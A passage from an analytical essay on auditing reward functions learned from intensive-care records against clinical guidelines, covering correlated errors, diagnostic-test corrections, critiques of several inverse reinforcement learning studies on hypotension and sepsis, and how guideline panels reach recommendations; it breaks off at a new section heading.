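Whether copying from a guideline matters depends on the auditor's question. Doctors who learned their aims from a guideline do have those aims, so a match can correctly show that the software recovered them, but it gives little further evidence that the aims are good for patients. If the analyst uses the guideline to choose among reward functions, that spoils the comparison for both purposes.

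### More than two possible answers

A match on an exact number can be stronger evidence than a match on a direction. With k possible answers, and errors spread evenly among the wrong ones, two wrong sources agree only one time in k − 1, so the factor for a match becomes (k − 1)q/(1 − q). With p at 0.7 and q at 0.6, a match raises confidence to 0.93 when there are five possible answers, compared with 0.78 when there are two. A mismatch also lowers confidence further, to 0.51, because both sources may now be wrong in different ways.

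Lawyers reason similarly about testimony. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) describes a witness whose story would clear the defendant but is odd enough to seem invented. If a second, independent witness tells a similar story, both become more believable, since two liars would be unlikely to invent the same odd story.

Errors often cluster, however. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when language models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. If wrong clinical answers coincided that often, a match would give a confidence of 0.80, nearly back to the two-answer figure. The 87 percent is for legal questions and may not apply to medicine, but clinical numbers probably cluster too. A doctor and a panel who are both wrong about the best blood pressure are more likely to settle on 65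 or 70 than on 67.3.

The auditor's tolerance also affects how likely a coincidental match is. If the auditor counts any learned target within 5 mm Hg of the recommended one as a match, there are fewer distinct answers, so a match by chance is more likely.

### Why twenty matches are not twenty confirmations

Suppose an auditor compares a learned objective with twenty recommendations and all of them match. If the objective is highest at a MAP of 65, it will probably favour a vasopressor at 50, 55 and 60, so three recommendations about those pressures would all test the same feature of the reward function. Every element of the objective may also depend on the same estimate of how patients respond to treatment, and the recommendations may come from one panel that relied on overlapping trials.

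Statisticians measure the loss with an effective number of independent observations,

n_eff = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ],

where k is the number of observations and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine language models from seven model families. They judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference standard was the majority opinion of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine votes carried as much information as 2.18 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. Adding more models would not help much, because n_eff can never exceed 1/φ, about 2.6 here.

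At the same correlation, the auditor's twenty matches would be worth about 2.4 independent ones. A sound method that is right on 90 percent of two-way questions would match recommendations that are right 95 percent of the time in 86 percent of cases. A useless method that is right on half the questions would match them in 50 percent. Each independent match therefore multiplies the odds that the method is sound rather than useless by 1.72. Twenty such matches would multiply the odds by more than 50,000, but 2.4 would multiply them by less than 4. This conversion is rough, and an auditor would need a separate estimate of φ because Kohli's judges all answered the same questions, while an audit's recommendations address different ones.

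Running several IRL programs on the same records doesn't solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors. In samples of 100 comparisons, counting every judge's vote as a separate observation produced a statistically significant result 79 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent when each comparison was counted once. An auditor can take a similar precaution by grouping recommendations that rest on the same trials, or test the same part of the objective, and counting each group once.

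### Corrections from medical statistics

Medical researchers have long had to judge new diagnostic tests against imperfect ones. They describe a test by its sensitivity, the share of ill people it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. In an audit, a learned element that is right corresponds to an ill person, and a match corresponds to a positive result.

Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill, and gave a correction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by writing the positive results as the sum of correct detections and false alarms, then solving for the true share:

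true share = (positive share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For two-way questions with independent errors, sensitivity and specificity both equal q. A right element matches only when the recommendation is right, and a wrong element conflicts with it only when the recommendation is right. If M is the match rate, the share of learned elements that are right is therefore

(M + q − 1) / (2q − 1).

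Suppose 13 of 20 recommendations match, so M is 0.65. If q is 0.95, the corrected share is 67 percent. If q is 0.6, it is 125 percent, which is impossible. At that q the correction divides by only 0.2, which magnifies chance fluctuations in a sample of 20. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often AI systems recommended items missing from a catalogue. Three of the four corrected rates for one film catalogue fell below zero because the specificity was based on just three labelled examples.

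*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction needs a calibration set, a sample of cases whose true answers are known. An auditor could build a small one from questions that large trials later settled. The value of q estimated from that set might not apply to questions that remain open, because trialists choose what to test and weakly supported advice is probably wrong more often. The rate of reversals is another rough guide to q, with a similar limitation.

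Even when the reference standard's accuracy is known, the choice of correction for its errors can greatly change a test's estimated accuracy. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed a test for precancerous cells in patients with HIV, which earlier researchers had compared with biopsies. The biopsies had a sensitivity of 0.74 and a specificity of 0.91. The new test's uncorrected sensitivity was 0.65. One correction raised it to 0.89 and another lowered it to 0.50. In simulations, the first correction performed better when the test's errors were independent of the biopsy's, but both corrections failed when the errors were substantially related.

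Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate the error rates of two tests when neither test's rates are known. Their latent-class model treats each person's true state as unobserved and looks for the error rates that best explain the pattern of results. They apply both tests to everyone in two populations with different rates of disease. Each population gives three independent proportions, and the total of six is just enough to estimate six unknowns: two error rates for each test and the prevalence of disease in each population.

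They tried it on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from an American school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. The model estimated that 2.7 percent of the first group and 71.7 percent of the second had the disease, and that the tests missed 3.4 and 3.1 percent of cases. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests had missed 3.0 and 3.3 percent. The estimates were close to these figures even though the method assumes independent errors, and two skin tests might well fail on the same people.

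An auditor would treat the learned objective and the guideline as the two tests, and clinical questions as the patients. The auditor would need many questions, divided into two groups in which "more is better" is true at different rates. Each source's error rates would have to be the same in both groups, and the two sources would have to err independently. The auditor would also need to know in advance that at least one source is better than chance, because swapping right and wrong in any solution gives another that fits the data equally well. One guideline and one learned objective probably overlap on too few questions, and copying between them would break the independence assumption.

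Some latent-class models allow for related errors, but they need more tests or prior beliefs about the error rates. According to *Bayesian approaches to modeling the conditional dependence between multiple diagnostic tests* (2001), classical versions need at least four different tests. An auditor might add interviews and written orders to the objective and the guideline, although all four may reflect the same training. Bayesian versions can use fewer tests, but the auditor must justify the prior beliefs. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reports that models with different assumptions about dependence can fit equally well yet give different error rates, so the data may not show which model is right. Still, the simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* suggest that wrongly assuming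 independence is much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect.

When a test and its standard tend to make the same mistakes, comparing them can overstate the test's accuracy. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an invented example in which a test detects 80 percent of cases and the standard detects half. Measured against that standard, the test appears to detect the correct 80 percent if the two miss cases independently, but 96 percent if their results among ill people have a correlation of 0.4.

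The error can run in either direction, depending on how common the disease is. Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012) considered a test and a standard that both have a sensitivity and specificity of 80 percent and make moderately correlated errors. Comparing the two underestimates the test's sensitivity when the disease is rare and overestimates it when the disease is common. With a correlation of 0.5, the test's apparent sensitivity is 69 percent if a tenth of patients are ill and 89 percent if nine-tenths are. An auditor who suspects shared error therefore can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from the match rate.

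*Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviews AI software for detecting inflammation around the roots of teeth. One commercial product had a sensitivity of 92.3 percent when the standard was expert consensus on the same images. Its sensitivity was 47.9 percent when the standard was a separate three-dimensional scan, read by people who did not know the software's results. Neither the software nor the experts can find a lesion that the image does not show, so hiding the software's output from the experts would not have removed the problem. Keeping a guideline panel unaware of the learned objective has the same weakness if both depend on the same trials.

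### When nobody knows q

All of these calculations use q, which guidelines do not state. Their grades of evidence can't replace it. A GRADE rating doesn't give the probability that an estimate is close to the true effect, and even an estimate that is far off can give the right answer to a question with two possible answers. For example, an estimate that a drug cuts deaths by 20 percent may be far too high even though the drug saves lives. So q can be fairly high even when the grade is low.

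An auditor can respond by using ranges. Suppose p lies between 0.6 and 0.8, and c between 0 and 0.8. If the auditor judges that q for a well-supported recommendation is between 0.9 and 0.99, confidence after a match is at least 0.90 whichever values in these ranges are correct. For a poorly supported recommendation, with q between 0.5 and 0.8, confidence could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.94. The auditor could base a decision on the first result, but the second range is so wide that the match has settled very little. *Catching One in Five* (2026) took a similar approach to an AI judge that missed about four in five defects in other AI systems' work. It recalculated the true defect rate under several assumed values of the judge's specificity and treated the result, three to six times the reported rate, only as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

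It can be easier to ask how high q would have to be. If there is no copying, q must be at least 0.79 for a match to raise confidence from 0.7 to 0.9. If c is 0.5, q must be at least 0.87 for the same increase. Two people who disagree about the value of q may still agree on whether it is above such a threshold.

If the range for q extends below 0.5, the auditor can't tell whether a match should raise or lower confidence. The ranges are also judgements, so an auditor who wants the objective to pass can choose generous ones.

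Copying is harder to deal with because it can't be detected from the match rate. The objective and the guideline match 77 percent of the time if c is 0.5, p is 0.7 and q is 0.6, but also if there is no copying, p is 0.9 and q is 0.84. A match should leave the auditor's confidence at 0.66 in the first situation and 0.98 in the second, and the auditor can't tell which applies by making more comparisons of the same kind. Alkhattab and Bokhary reach the same conclusion about dental software, where the overlap between the software's blind spots and the experts' can't be estimated without examining cases the experts missed. They recommend checking against information the software did not use. For a learned objective, that could be a trial that finished after the doctors made their decisions and the panel published its advice.

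## Clinical studies that compared learned objectives with guidelines

Researchers who infer doctors' objectives from hospital records have mostly used checks that are easier than running a later trial. They measure how often the inferred objective leads to the same actions the doctors took (action matching), ask a clinician whether the result looks sensible, or compare it with published norms. Several also used the same public database, MIMIC, which covers intensive care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, so their findings may agree because of something peculiar to that hospital.

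### One reviewer and a cut-off of 47

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, in *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management* (2020), wanted a reward function that a doctor could read and correct. They took the records of 16,502 patients and divided each stay into half-hour steps. At each step the doctor gave one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid and one of five dose levels of vasopressor, for 25 possible actions.

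Their method, adversarial IRL, trains two programs against each other. One chooses treatments, and the other is trained to distinguish the resulting patient histories from real ones. The second program's scores are the first program's reward, and training continues until the two kinds of history are hard to tell apart.

Intensive-care doctors had told the researchers in interviews that they think about measurements in ranges, such as acceptable or worrying. The reward function therefore divided each of five measurements into three ranges: mean arterial pressure, heart rate, urine output, creatinine (which rises when the kidneys fail) and lactate (which rises when tissues lack oxygen). The software chose the boundaries between ranges. Of the 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations, about 73 received a reward that differed noticeably from zero.

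The readable reward function scored 64.43 percent on action matching, and an opaque neural network scored 71.08 percent. Both started from a policy that imitated the doctors and had scored 73.69 percent. Inferring a reward lowered the score in both cases, so the scores are not evidence that either version had found the doctors' goals.

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez then showed the readable version to one practising intensivist. He agreed that doctors give these treatments to raise blood pressure and urine output, and he found the trends for the other three measurements consistent with better health. The software put the boundary between low and middling blood pressure near 47, which was lower than he expected and far below the usual target of 65. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez suggest that this boundary could still make sense, since a doctor might act at 55 to avoid reaching 47.

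That may be true, but the same explanation would have worked for a boundary of 40 or 52. Similarly, when the ranges for heart rate, creatinine and lactate differed from the reviewer's own, he suggested that fluids and vasopressors don't mainly target those measurements. The reward function also sometimes put creatinine ahead of blood pressure, which he thought was wrong, and Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez pointed to the imperfect action matching. With mismatches explained this way, it is hard to say what result would have counted against the method.

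The review was also less independent than it looks because clinicians had helped choose the five measurements. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that other readable reward functions might explain the same decisions. When they repeated the training, the best-rated and worst-rated combinations stayed much the same, but the order of those in between changed. An auditor should therefore give little weight to any match that depends on how the middle combinations are ordered.

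### A simulation with a known objective

Chang and colleagues (2021) used 29 measurements instead of five, and tried to explain each treatment by the results that a doctor could expect from it. Their method has four steps:

1. A neural network learns to predict which treatment doctors give, using the patient's history.
2. Another network learns to predict the patient's next condition under each possible treatment. To correct for confounding, the software gives extra weight to cases in which the doctor's choice was unusual for that patient. This works only if the records include everything that affected both the treatment and the result.
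3. A policy chooses treatments for the recorded patients, and the second network predicts what would happen to them.
4. A further program learns to tell these predicted results from the real ones, and its scores provide the reward that improves the policy. Steps 3 and 4 alternate.

The reward is a generalised additive model, which means that it adds up a separate curve for each measurement:

r(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₂₉(x₂₉).

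A doctor can look at each curve on its own. For comparison, Chang and colleagues also fitted a linear version, in which every curve is a straight line. With a straight line, more of something can count as better or worse, but a middle range can't count as best.

They first tested both versions on a simulated sepsis ward with four vital signs and eight treatment combinations. They wrote the true reward themselves, once with curves and once with straight lines, and generated 5,000 patient histories from the best possible policy. The table shows how much reward each learned policy earned and how far its reward function was from the true one.

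| True reward | Discount factor | Learned reward | Total earned (best possible policy) | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curved | 0.9 | Curved | −0.894 (−0.883) | 0.282 |
| Curved | 0.9 | Linear | −6.449 (−0.883) | 0.471 |
| Linear | 0.9 | Curved | 1.682 (1.708) | 0.073 |
| Linear | 0.9 | Linear | 1.698 (1.708) | 0.016 |
| Linear | 0.5 | Curved | 0.344 (0.345) | 0.195 |
| Linear | 0.5 | Linear | 0.343 (0.345) | 0.343 |

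The curved version did well throughout, and the linear version failed badly when the true reward was curved. The last row is the most useful for an auditor. The linear model had exactly the right form and its policy earned over 99 percent of the possible reward, yet it had the direction for glucose backwards. The policy's behaviour gave almost no sign of the mistake, but an auditor with a correct rule about glucose would have noticed it at once.

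Chang and colleagues gave the software the simulator's own rules for how patients respond, so it did not have to estimate those responses. With real records it would have to, and Skalse and Abate showed that errors in such estimates can badly distort the inferred reward.

### What action matching missed

Chang and colleagues divided 9,404 real intensive-care stays into two-hour windows. On these data, the linear model scored 74.8 percent for action matching and the curved model scored 74.7 percent. All seven methods compared scored between 72.0 and 74.8 percent. The action-matching scores therefore gave no reason to prefer the curved model.

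The two reward functions nevertheless differed in basic ways. The curved one rose as MAP passed 65, fell once lactate passed 2, and increased with the patient's level of consciousness. The linear one gave higher rewards for high lactate and deeper coma. Its policy gave fluids but never vasopressors, although the doctors in the records used both.

A policy can ignore a whole class of drug and still score well if doctors seldom choose that drug. For example, if doctors gave no treatment in 70 percent of windows, a policy that never treated anyone would score 70 percent. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez described the actions in their data as hugely imbalanced and found that their models did worst at high doses. The sickest patients get those doses, so a high average score can hide failures where the objective matters most.

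Imitating doctors also inflates the action-matching score. Chang and colleagues kept their policy close to the doctors' decisions during the first half of training. When they removed this constraint, action matching fell from 74.7 to 12.9 percent. They warn that a policy can score well because of such constraints alone, whatever its reward. The measure also covers only situations that the doctors' own treatment produced, so it doesn't test how a policy would act in other situations it might lead patients into.

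This is the strongest case for checking a learned objective against published norms, because the norms distinguished two models that action matching could not. The missing vasopressors are independent evidence that the linear model was worse.

However, some of the linear model's failures were inevitable. Body temperature should stay between about 36 and 38 degrees, and a straight line cannot peak inside that range. Lactate and consciousness are fairer tests because a straight line could have represented them correctly.

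A slope in the wrong direction may also be less wrong than it looks if the model includes related measurements. Chang and colleagues found that the linear reward fell as systolic pressure, the peak pressure in each heartbeat, increased. But the model also included mean arterial pressure (MAP), which is roughly a third of the systolic pressure plus two-thirds of the diastolic pressure, the low point between beats. If the reward were 3 × MAP − 0.5 × systolic pressure, and the systolic and diastolic pressures both rose by 10, MAP would also rise by 10 and the reward would change by 30 − 5 = +25. The reward would increase with overall blood pressure even though its systolic slope is negative. Chang and colleagues attribute many of the reversed slopes to correlated measurements. The curved model contains the same measurements, so an auditor needs the same caution when comparing its curves with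 norms one at a time.

### Normal ranges from consumer websites

Chang and colleagues report that the curved model matches several "clinical guidelines". Their appendix lists 15 ranges, none of which comes from a guideline panel's recommendation on treating hypotension. Eight come from information pages of American hospitals and medical centres such as the Mayo Clinic, four from the health websites Healthline, WebMD and Medical News Today, and one from Wikipedia. The range for systolic pressure combines a medical article with a Mayo Clinic page, and the range for lactate has no source.

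The ranges in the appendix are mostly normal ranges, which describe healthy people. A treatment target for someone critically ill can be quite different. The appendix gives a normal MAP of 70 to 100, while the sepsis panel's initial target is 65. The main text uses 65 to 100, which comes from a reward function that clinicians designed for an earlier project. A learned threshold of 65 falls within that range but outside the appendix's.

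The guideline range for blood urea nitrogen (BUN), a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, appears to be in the wrong units. The appendix gives 2.1 to 8.5, citing the Mayo Clinic, and Chang and colleagues report that the learned reward drops sharply at around 8, "similar to the clinical guideline". The Mayo Clinic gives normal BUN as about 6 to 24 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), the unit American laboratories use. The same range is 2.1 to 8.5 in millimoles per litre, which other countries use. The patients' BUN was probably recorded in mg/dL, because they were in Boston and *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, which uses records from the same hospital, reports creatinine in mg/dL.

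Unless Chang and colleagues converted the readings first, the match at 8 is therefore not a real match. In American units, 8 is near the bottom of the normal range, which Mayo Clinic Laboratories' *Blood Urea Nitrogen (BUN), Serum* gives as 8 to 24 for men and 6 to 21 for women. The reward would be dropping at a level that most healthy people exceed. The general trend, that high BUN is bad, would still be right.

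The potassium range, 2.5 to 5.1 millimoles per litre, comes from a page about low potassium. Laboratories usually set the lower limit of normal at about 3.5, and a level of 2.5 is dangerously low. A reward function could give a patient at 2.7 as high a reward as one at 4 and still agree with this range. The upper limit is reasonable, so the finding that the reward falls for high potassium is sounder.

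For urine, the appendix gives a range of 400 and above, without a unit, and cites a page about decreased urine output. Doctors commonly use 400 millilitres a day as the threshold for abnormally low output, but the data were in two-hour windows, and 400 millilitres a day is about 33 millilitres per window. An output of 400 millilitres in every window would be 4.8 litres a day. Elsewhere in the appendix, Chang and colleagues report that the reward is much lower below a different threshold, 50. If that means 50 millilitres in two hours, or 600 a day, the software may have learned something sensible that would have been judged wrong against the range of 400 and above.

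Chang and colleagues treated agreement with the guidelines as evidence for the model, but did not give disagreement the same weight against it. The curved model gave high rewards to a systolic pressure of around 200 and to abnormally low blood oxygen, and they attribute both results to artefacts of the method. This is plausible for systolic pressure, because their type of curve flattens where there are few data, and patients with hypotension rarely reach 200. But the same method produced the results that agreed with the guidelines, so some of those may be artefacts too.

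Excusing misfits can make a useless curve much more likely to pass an audit. Suppose such a curve has an independent 50 percent chance of being right at each end of a normal range. It is right at both ends 25 percent of the time. If an auditor also accepts curves that are right at only one end, calling the misfit at the other an artefact, the curve passes 75 percent of the time. Auditors can avoid this by deciding in advance which parts of each curve they will count.

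The poor sources matter more for some findings than for others. Deep coma is clearly a bad outcome, so a web page is a good enough source for showing that a model is wrong to reward it. But agreement on an exact threshold is only meaningful if the reference number is right, and at least three of the 15 ranges had the wrong unit, the wrong time period or a doubtful limit.

### Removing the doctors who disagree

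IRL assumes that doctors mostly choose well. In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care* (2024), Doshi-Velez and other Harvard researchers tried to make this assumption more realistic by removing poor decisions from the data. Separately for 4,488 patients with hypotension and 6,224 with sepsis, they grouped the patients' conditions into 200 typical states and inferred a reward for each state. They then ranked the patients' records by how far the treatment fell short of the best action under that reward, discarded the worst half, and inferred the reward again from the rest.

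The researchers report that the best-rated states were then generally closer to clinical norms, but their figures for hypotension do not support this. In the main analysis, average creatinine in the 25 best-rated states rose from 1.42 to 1.44 mg/dL, lactate from 1.95 to 1.98 millimoles per litre, and the liver enzyme ALT from 120.9 to 122.5 units per litre. High values of all three are bad, so these small changes were in the wrong direction.

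An appendix compares this pruning with removing half of the records at random and with keeping only the 20 percent closest to the consensus. The table shows how the averages in the best-rated states changed.

| Measurement | Half closest to consensus | Random half | 20 percent closest to consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine (mg/dL) | +0.02 | 0.00 | +0.15 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | +0.03 | 0.00 | +0.22 |
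| ALT (units/L) | +1.62 | +0.43 | +21.40 |
| AST, another liver enzyme (units/L) | +2.50 | +3.24 | +45.24 |
| Heart rate (beats/min) | +2.02 | +0.04 | +25.15 |

Stricter pruning moved most measurements in the best-rated states further from normal, with the average heart rate rising from 77 to 103. If pruning removed bad decisions, these measurements should have moved closer to normal. Blood pressure was an exception, with mean arterial pressure (MAP) rising from 68.6 to 71.2.

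The results for the worst-rated states are more favourable. After the researchers removed half of the records, average ALT in those states rose from about 400 to 813 and lactate from 4.5 to 5.3, so the second reward function gave its lowest ratings to sicker patients. Removing records at random had little effect on either measure. But ALT varied so much between states that a few extreme values could account for the rise in ALT.

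In sepsis, pruning lowered the average heart rate from 91 to 86, but the oxygen figures are strange. Patients in the best-rated states were breathing 97 percent oxygen on average before pruning and 100 percent afterwards, with no variation between states. Ordinary air is 21 percent oxygen. Chang and colleagues had counted a reward that fell above 50 percent oxygen as a match with clinical norms, and doctors give pure oxygen to patients whose lungs are failing, so it is an unlikely sign of success. The figure may come from a fault in the data, since oxygen averaged 91 percent or more even in the worst-rated sepsis states, compared with about 50 percent in the hypotension data.

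Before any learning took place, the researchers had also filled in a normal value that physicians recommended whenever a patient had no reading yet for a measurement. A state could therefore look healthy partly because nobody had tested the patients in it.

Even a clear move towards the norms would have been hard to interpret, because the researchers judged records poor if they disagreed with the first reward function, then learned the second only from the rest. If most staff kept older patients' MAP in the low 70s and a minority kept it near 62, pruning would tend to remove the minority's records, although their practice is closer to the 2026 sepsis recommendation. The researchers acknowledge that an inaccurate first model could lead them to discard relevant data.

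They made one comparison that didn't depend on the reward function. They detected no relation, in either disease, between whether a patient's record was removed and whether the patient died in hospital. Death is a crude measure of care, as they point out, but the result doesn't support the idea that the removed records contained worse decisions.

Still, the researchers conclude that Black patients with hypotension would benefit more than White patients from treatment that followed the consensus. They measure this benefit using the learned reward, so if the reward is wrong, their estimate of which patients receive worse care is also wrong.

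### Judging a reward by how patients fare

More recent work relies less on action matching and norms. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) learned a reward function from doctors' discharge summaries for 25,370 intensive-care stays. A language model read each summary and scored the patient's course from 1 to 5. The researchers paired stays with different scores and fitted the reward function to favour the one with the better score, using the same Bradley–Terry formula as the toxicity experiments. They then trained a treatment policy on this reward.

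Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries, and the language model's scores agreed with theirs almost as closely as theirs agreed with each other (0.910 compared with 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement). Tan and colleagues also shuffled the scores among patients and learned the reward again. The new reward had almost no relation to patients' outcomes, so the original must have drawn on real information in the scores.

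To test the policy, they asked whether patients did worse when their doctors departed further from it. They adjusted for age, other illnesses and how ill each patient was at the start. The table shows the change in each outcome when the doctors' distance from a policy increased by one standard deviation. It also includes a policy trained only on whether patients survived, and one that chose treatments at random.

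| Outcome | Policy from notes | Policy from survival | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital (log-odds) | +0.48 | +0.50 | −0.01 |
| Days alive without organ support, of the first seven | −0.84 | −0.62 | +0.21 |
| Hours until shock resolved | +7.79 | +5.12 | −4.17 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that the policy from notes is about as closely related to survival as the other policy and more closely related to recovery. They intended to judge it on outcomes independent of its training, but these outcomes are only partly independent. Scores of 1 and 2 mean that the patient died, and the instructions to the language model also covered discharge destination and new dialysis, which are both part of the outcome measures.

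A more serious difficulty is that distance from a policy can predict recovery for reasons unrelated to the policy's quality. The random policy contains no medical knowledge, yet shock resolved about four hours sooner in patients whose doctors departed further from it. This is probably because random choices give middling doses on average, so doctors who give nothing are far from the policy, and their patients tend to be less ill.

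The definitions add to the problem. Tan and colleagues count a patient as in shock for as long as the patient receives a vasopressor, and a day on vasopressors can't count as a day without organ support. A policy that never gave these drugs would be dangerous, but it would look excellent on both measures. The doctors who departed furthest from it would be those who gave the most vasopressors, and their patients would by definition have longer shock and fewer days without support. The same definitions favor any policy that recommends lighter treatment to some extent, and Tan and colleagues describe theirs as achieving good outcomes with less intervention.

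*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* describes a related failure in an earlier sepsis project, whose software recommended less aggressive treatment for severe cases. The records contained no severe cases that doctors had left untreated, so the software couldn't learn what happens without treatment.

Tan and colleagues repeated their analysis on 4,404 patients in Amsterdam, and the policy from notes was again most strongly associated with recovery. The random policy again produced a misleading result, with shock resolving 3.27 hours sooner. Repeating the analysis at a second hospital can show that a pattern isn't peculiar to Boston, but any flaw in how researchers measure it remains. Tan and colleagues state that their results are associations and do not establish that following the policy would help patients.

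They did not compare the reward with a guideline. An auditor who did so would have to consider whether the two share errors. The instructions reserve the top score for patients whose treatment was "timely and effective". A language model was probably trained on sepsis guidelines and may use them to judge timeliness.

### Learning from rejected advice

Ordinary records show what a clinician did, but not which alternatives the clinician considered and rejected. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose learning from overrides, cases where a clinician sees an AI system's advice and does something else. An override shows at least one option that the clinician saw and didn't take.

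It does not show why. Singh and colleagues, who work for a company called Altitude, distinguish five reasons:

- The clinician knows something about the patient that the software does not.
- The clinician has the same information and disagrees.
- The clinician agrees but lacks the time, staff or tools.
- A local protocol requires something else.
- The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the advice.

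An override is direct evidence of a clinician's values only when the clinician disagrees with the recommendation. A method that separated disagreement from other reasons for overriding could avoid mistaking a drug shortage for a preference. But clinicians don't label their overrides, so the software must infer the reason from their past behaviour, their colleagues' decisions and any explanation they give.

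Singh and colleagues worry most about the last reason on the list. In their example, guidelines recommend a certain drug for heart failure, but 35 of 50 primary-care clinicians decline to start it because they have never done so. Software that counted every override equally would rate the drug a bad choice. They propose weighting each decision by β₀ + β₁κ, where κ is an estimate of the clinician's capability between 0 and 1. With β₀ at 0.1 and β₁ at 1, 35 refusals by clinicians with a κ of 0.2 would have a combined weight of 10.5, while 15 acceptances by clinicians with a κ of 0.9 would have a combined weight of 15, so the software would keep the recommendation.

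The same calculation would also protect a wrong recommendation. The software estimates capability partly by how well its current reward function predicts a clinician's decisions, and its advice is initially based on guidelines. It could therefore underrate clinicians who correctly reject a bad guideline and give them less influence. Singh and colleagues recognise that the reward and capability estimates could reinforce each other. They propose testing the finished reward function on separate cases and rejecting it if the actions it scores highly are associated with worse patient outcomes. They add that this test works only if researchers can correct for confounding, which also affects the Boston and Amsterdam results.

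They also recommend auditing the system against guidelines, because once the software stops giving a piece of advice, it receives no more overrides that could teach it that stopping was wrong. A guideline can reveal that the advice is missing, but it is much weaker evidence for the advice that remains, which may have come from the guideline itself. Singh and colleagues have not yet published results, so it is still unclear whether patients' outcomes would expose a bad recommendation that survived because it matched the guideline.

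## Audits of how guidelines are made and what evidence supports them

How much weight a match with a guideline deserves depends on how often guideline recommendations are right, but panels do not publish that figure. Researchers have instead audited the guidelines by examining how panels searched for evidence, how good the evidence was, who paid the panel members, and whether a second panel would have reached the same conclusion.

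### How a panel gets from a question to a recommendation

A panel begins by stating a question that specifies the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcomes that count. For blood pressure, these might be adults with septic shock, a target of 65, a higher target, and death within 90 days. The choice of outcomes already reflects the panel's values. *When probiotics guidelines differ* (Preidis, Szajewska and colleagues, 2026) describes two societies that considered probiotics for premature babies. The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) looked at six outcomes, including death, blood infection and length of stay, and endorsed 13 bacterial strains or combinations. Its European pediatric counterpart, ESPGHAN, concentrated on one dangerous bowel disease and endorsed two.

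The panel or its staff then search for studies. Lin, Di and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, repeated this work for 12 questions from British eye-care guidelines, using AI programs under expert supervision. They retrieved 25,744 records and kept 135 studies, but missed about 11 percent of those that the British panels had included. According to *Utilization of expert opinion in infectious diseases clinical guidelines*, a fifth of the guidelines in that field involved no literature search. Some panels rely on published reviews, which may be poor. *Analysis of European Association of Urology Guidelines 2023 and its adherence to GRADE methodology* cites an assessment of 81 systematic reviews behind American urology guidelines, which rated 47 percent critically low in quality and about 1 percent high.

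Under GRADE, raters lower the certainty of evidence if the studies are biased, inconsistent, imprecise or only indirectly relevant, or if unfavourable results probably went unpublished. These are judgements, and *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* reports that agreement between raters on the overall grade ranges from fair to substantial. Indirectness, which concerns how closely the studies fit the question, requires the most judgement. An auditor who gives more weight to recommendations backed by high-certainty evidence is therefore relying on an imperfect measurement.

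The panel then weighs benefits against harms, costs and patients' preferences. For the *Saudi Clinical Practice Guideline for the Assessment and Management of Low Back Pain*, members entered their judgements in an online survey before each of seven meetings. They settled differences by discussion or, if necessary, by a 60 percent vote, and then voted on the recommendation. The sepsis panel required 80 percent agreement for a recommendation, so it would not have passed one on a 70–30 vote, which was enough to settle a judgement on the back pain panel. Members who agree on every fact may still disagree about whether a small benefit justifies a burdensome treatment. If a learned objective conflicts with such a recommendation, the reason may be that the doctors weigh the benefit differently from the panel.

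Outside experts usually review the draft. They can catch errors, but reviewers from the same specialty may share the panel's assumptions.

Finally, guidelines can go out of date between updates. Lin and colleagues put the typical update cycle at more than two years, and it can be much longer. The panel behind *Diagnosis and Management of Infectious Encephalitis in Adults* collected its members' declarations of interests in 2020, and the two sponsoring societies approved the text in November 2025. When Lin and colleagues had assessors compare a ten-year-old recommendation on artificial lenses with an updated one, 13.3 percent agreed that the old version was clinically acceptable and 66.7 percent agreed that the new one was. Doctors may change their practice before a panel updates its guideline, so a mismatch can mean that the guideline is out of date.

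Lin and colleagues' system also drafts recommendations, which matched the published British ones in 91.67 percent of cases. Its grades for certainty of evidence matched the official grades 86 percent of the time with expert supervision and 69 percent without it. If panels adopt such systems, guidelines could share errors with learned objectives that also depend on a language model, such as the objective Tan and colleagues derived from discharge summaries.

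### Rigour in European and American cardiology

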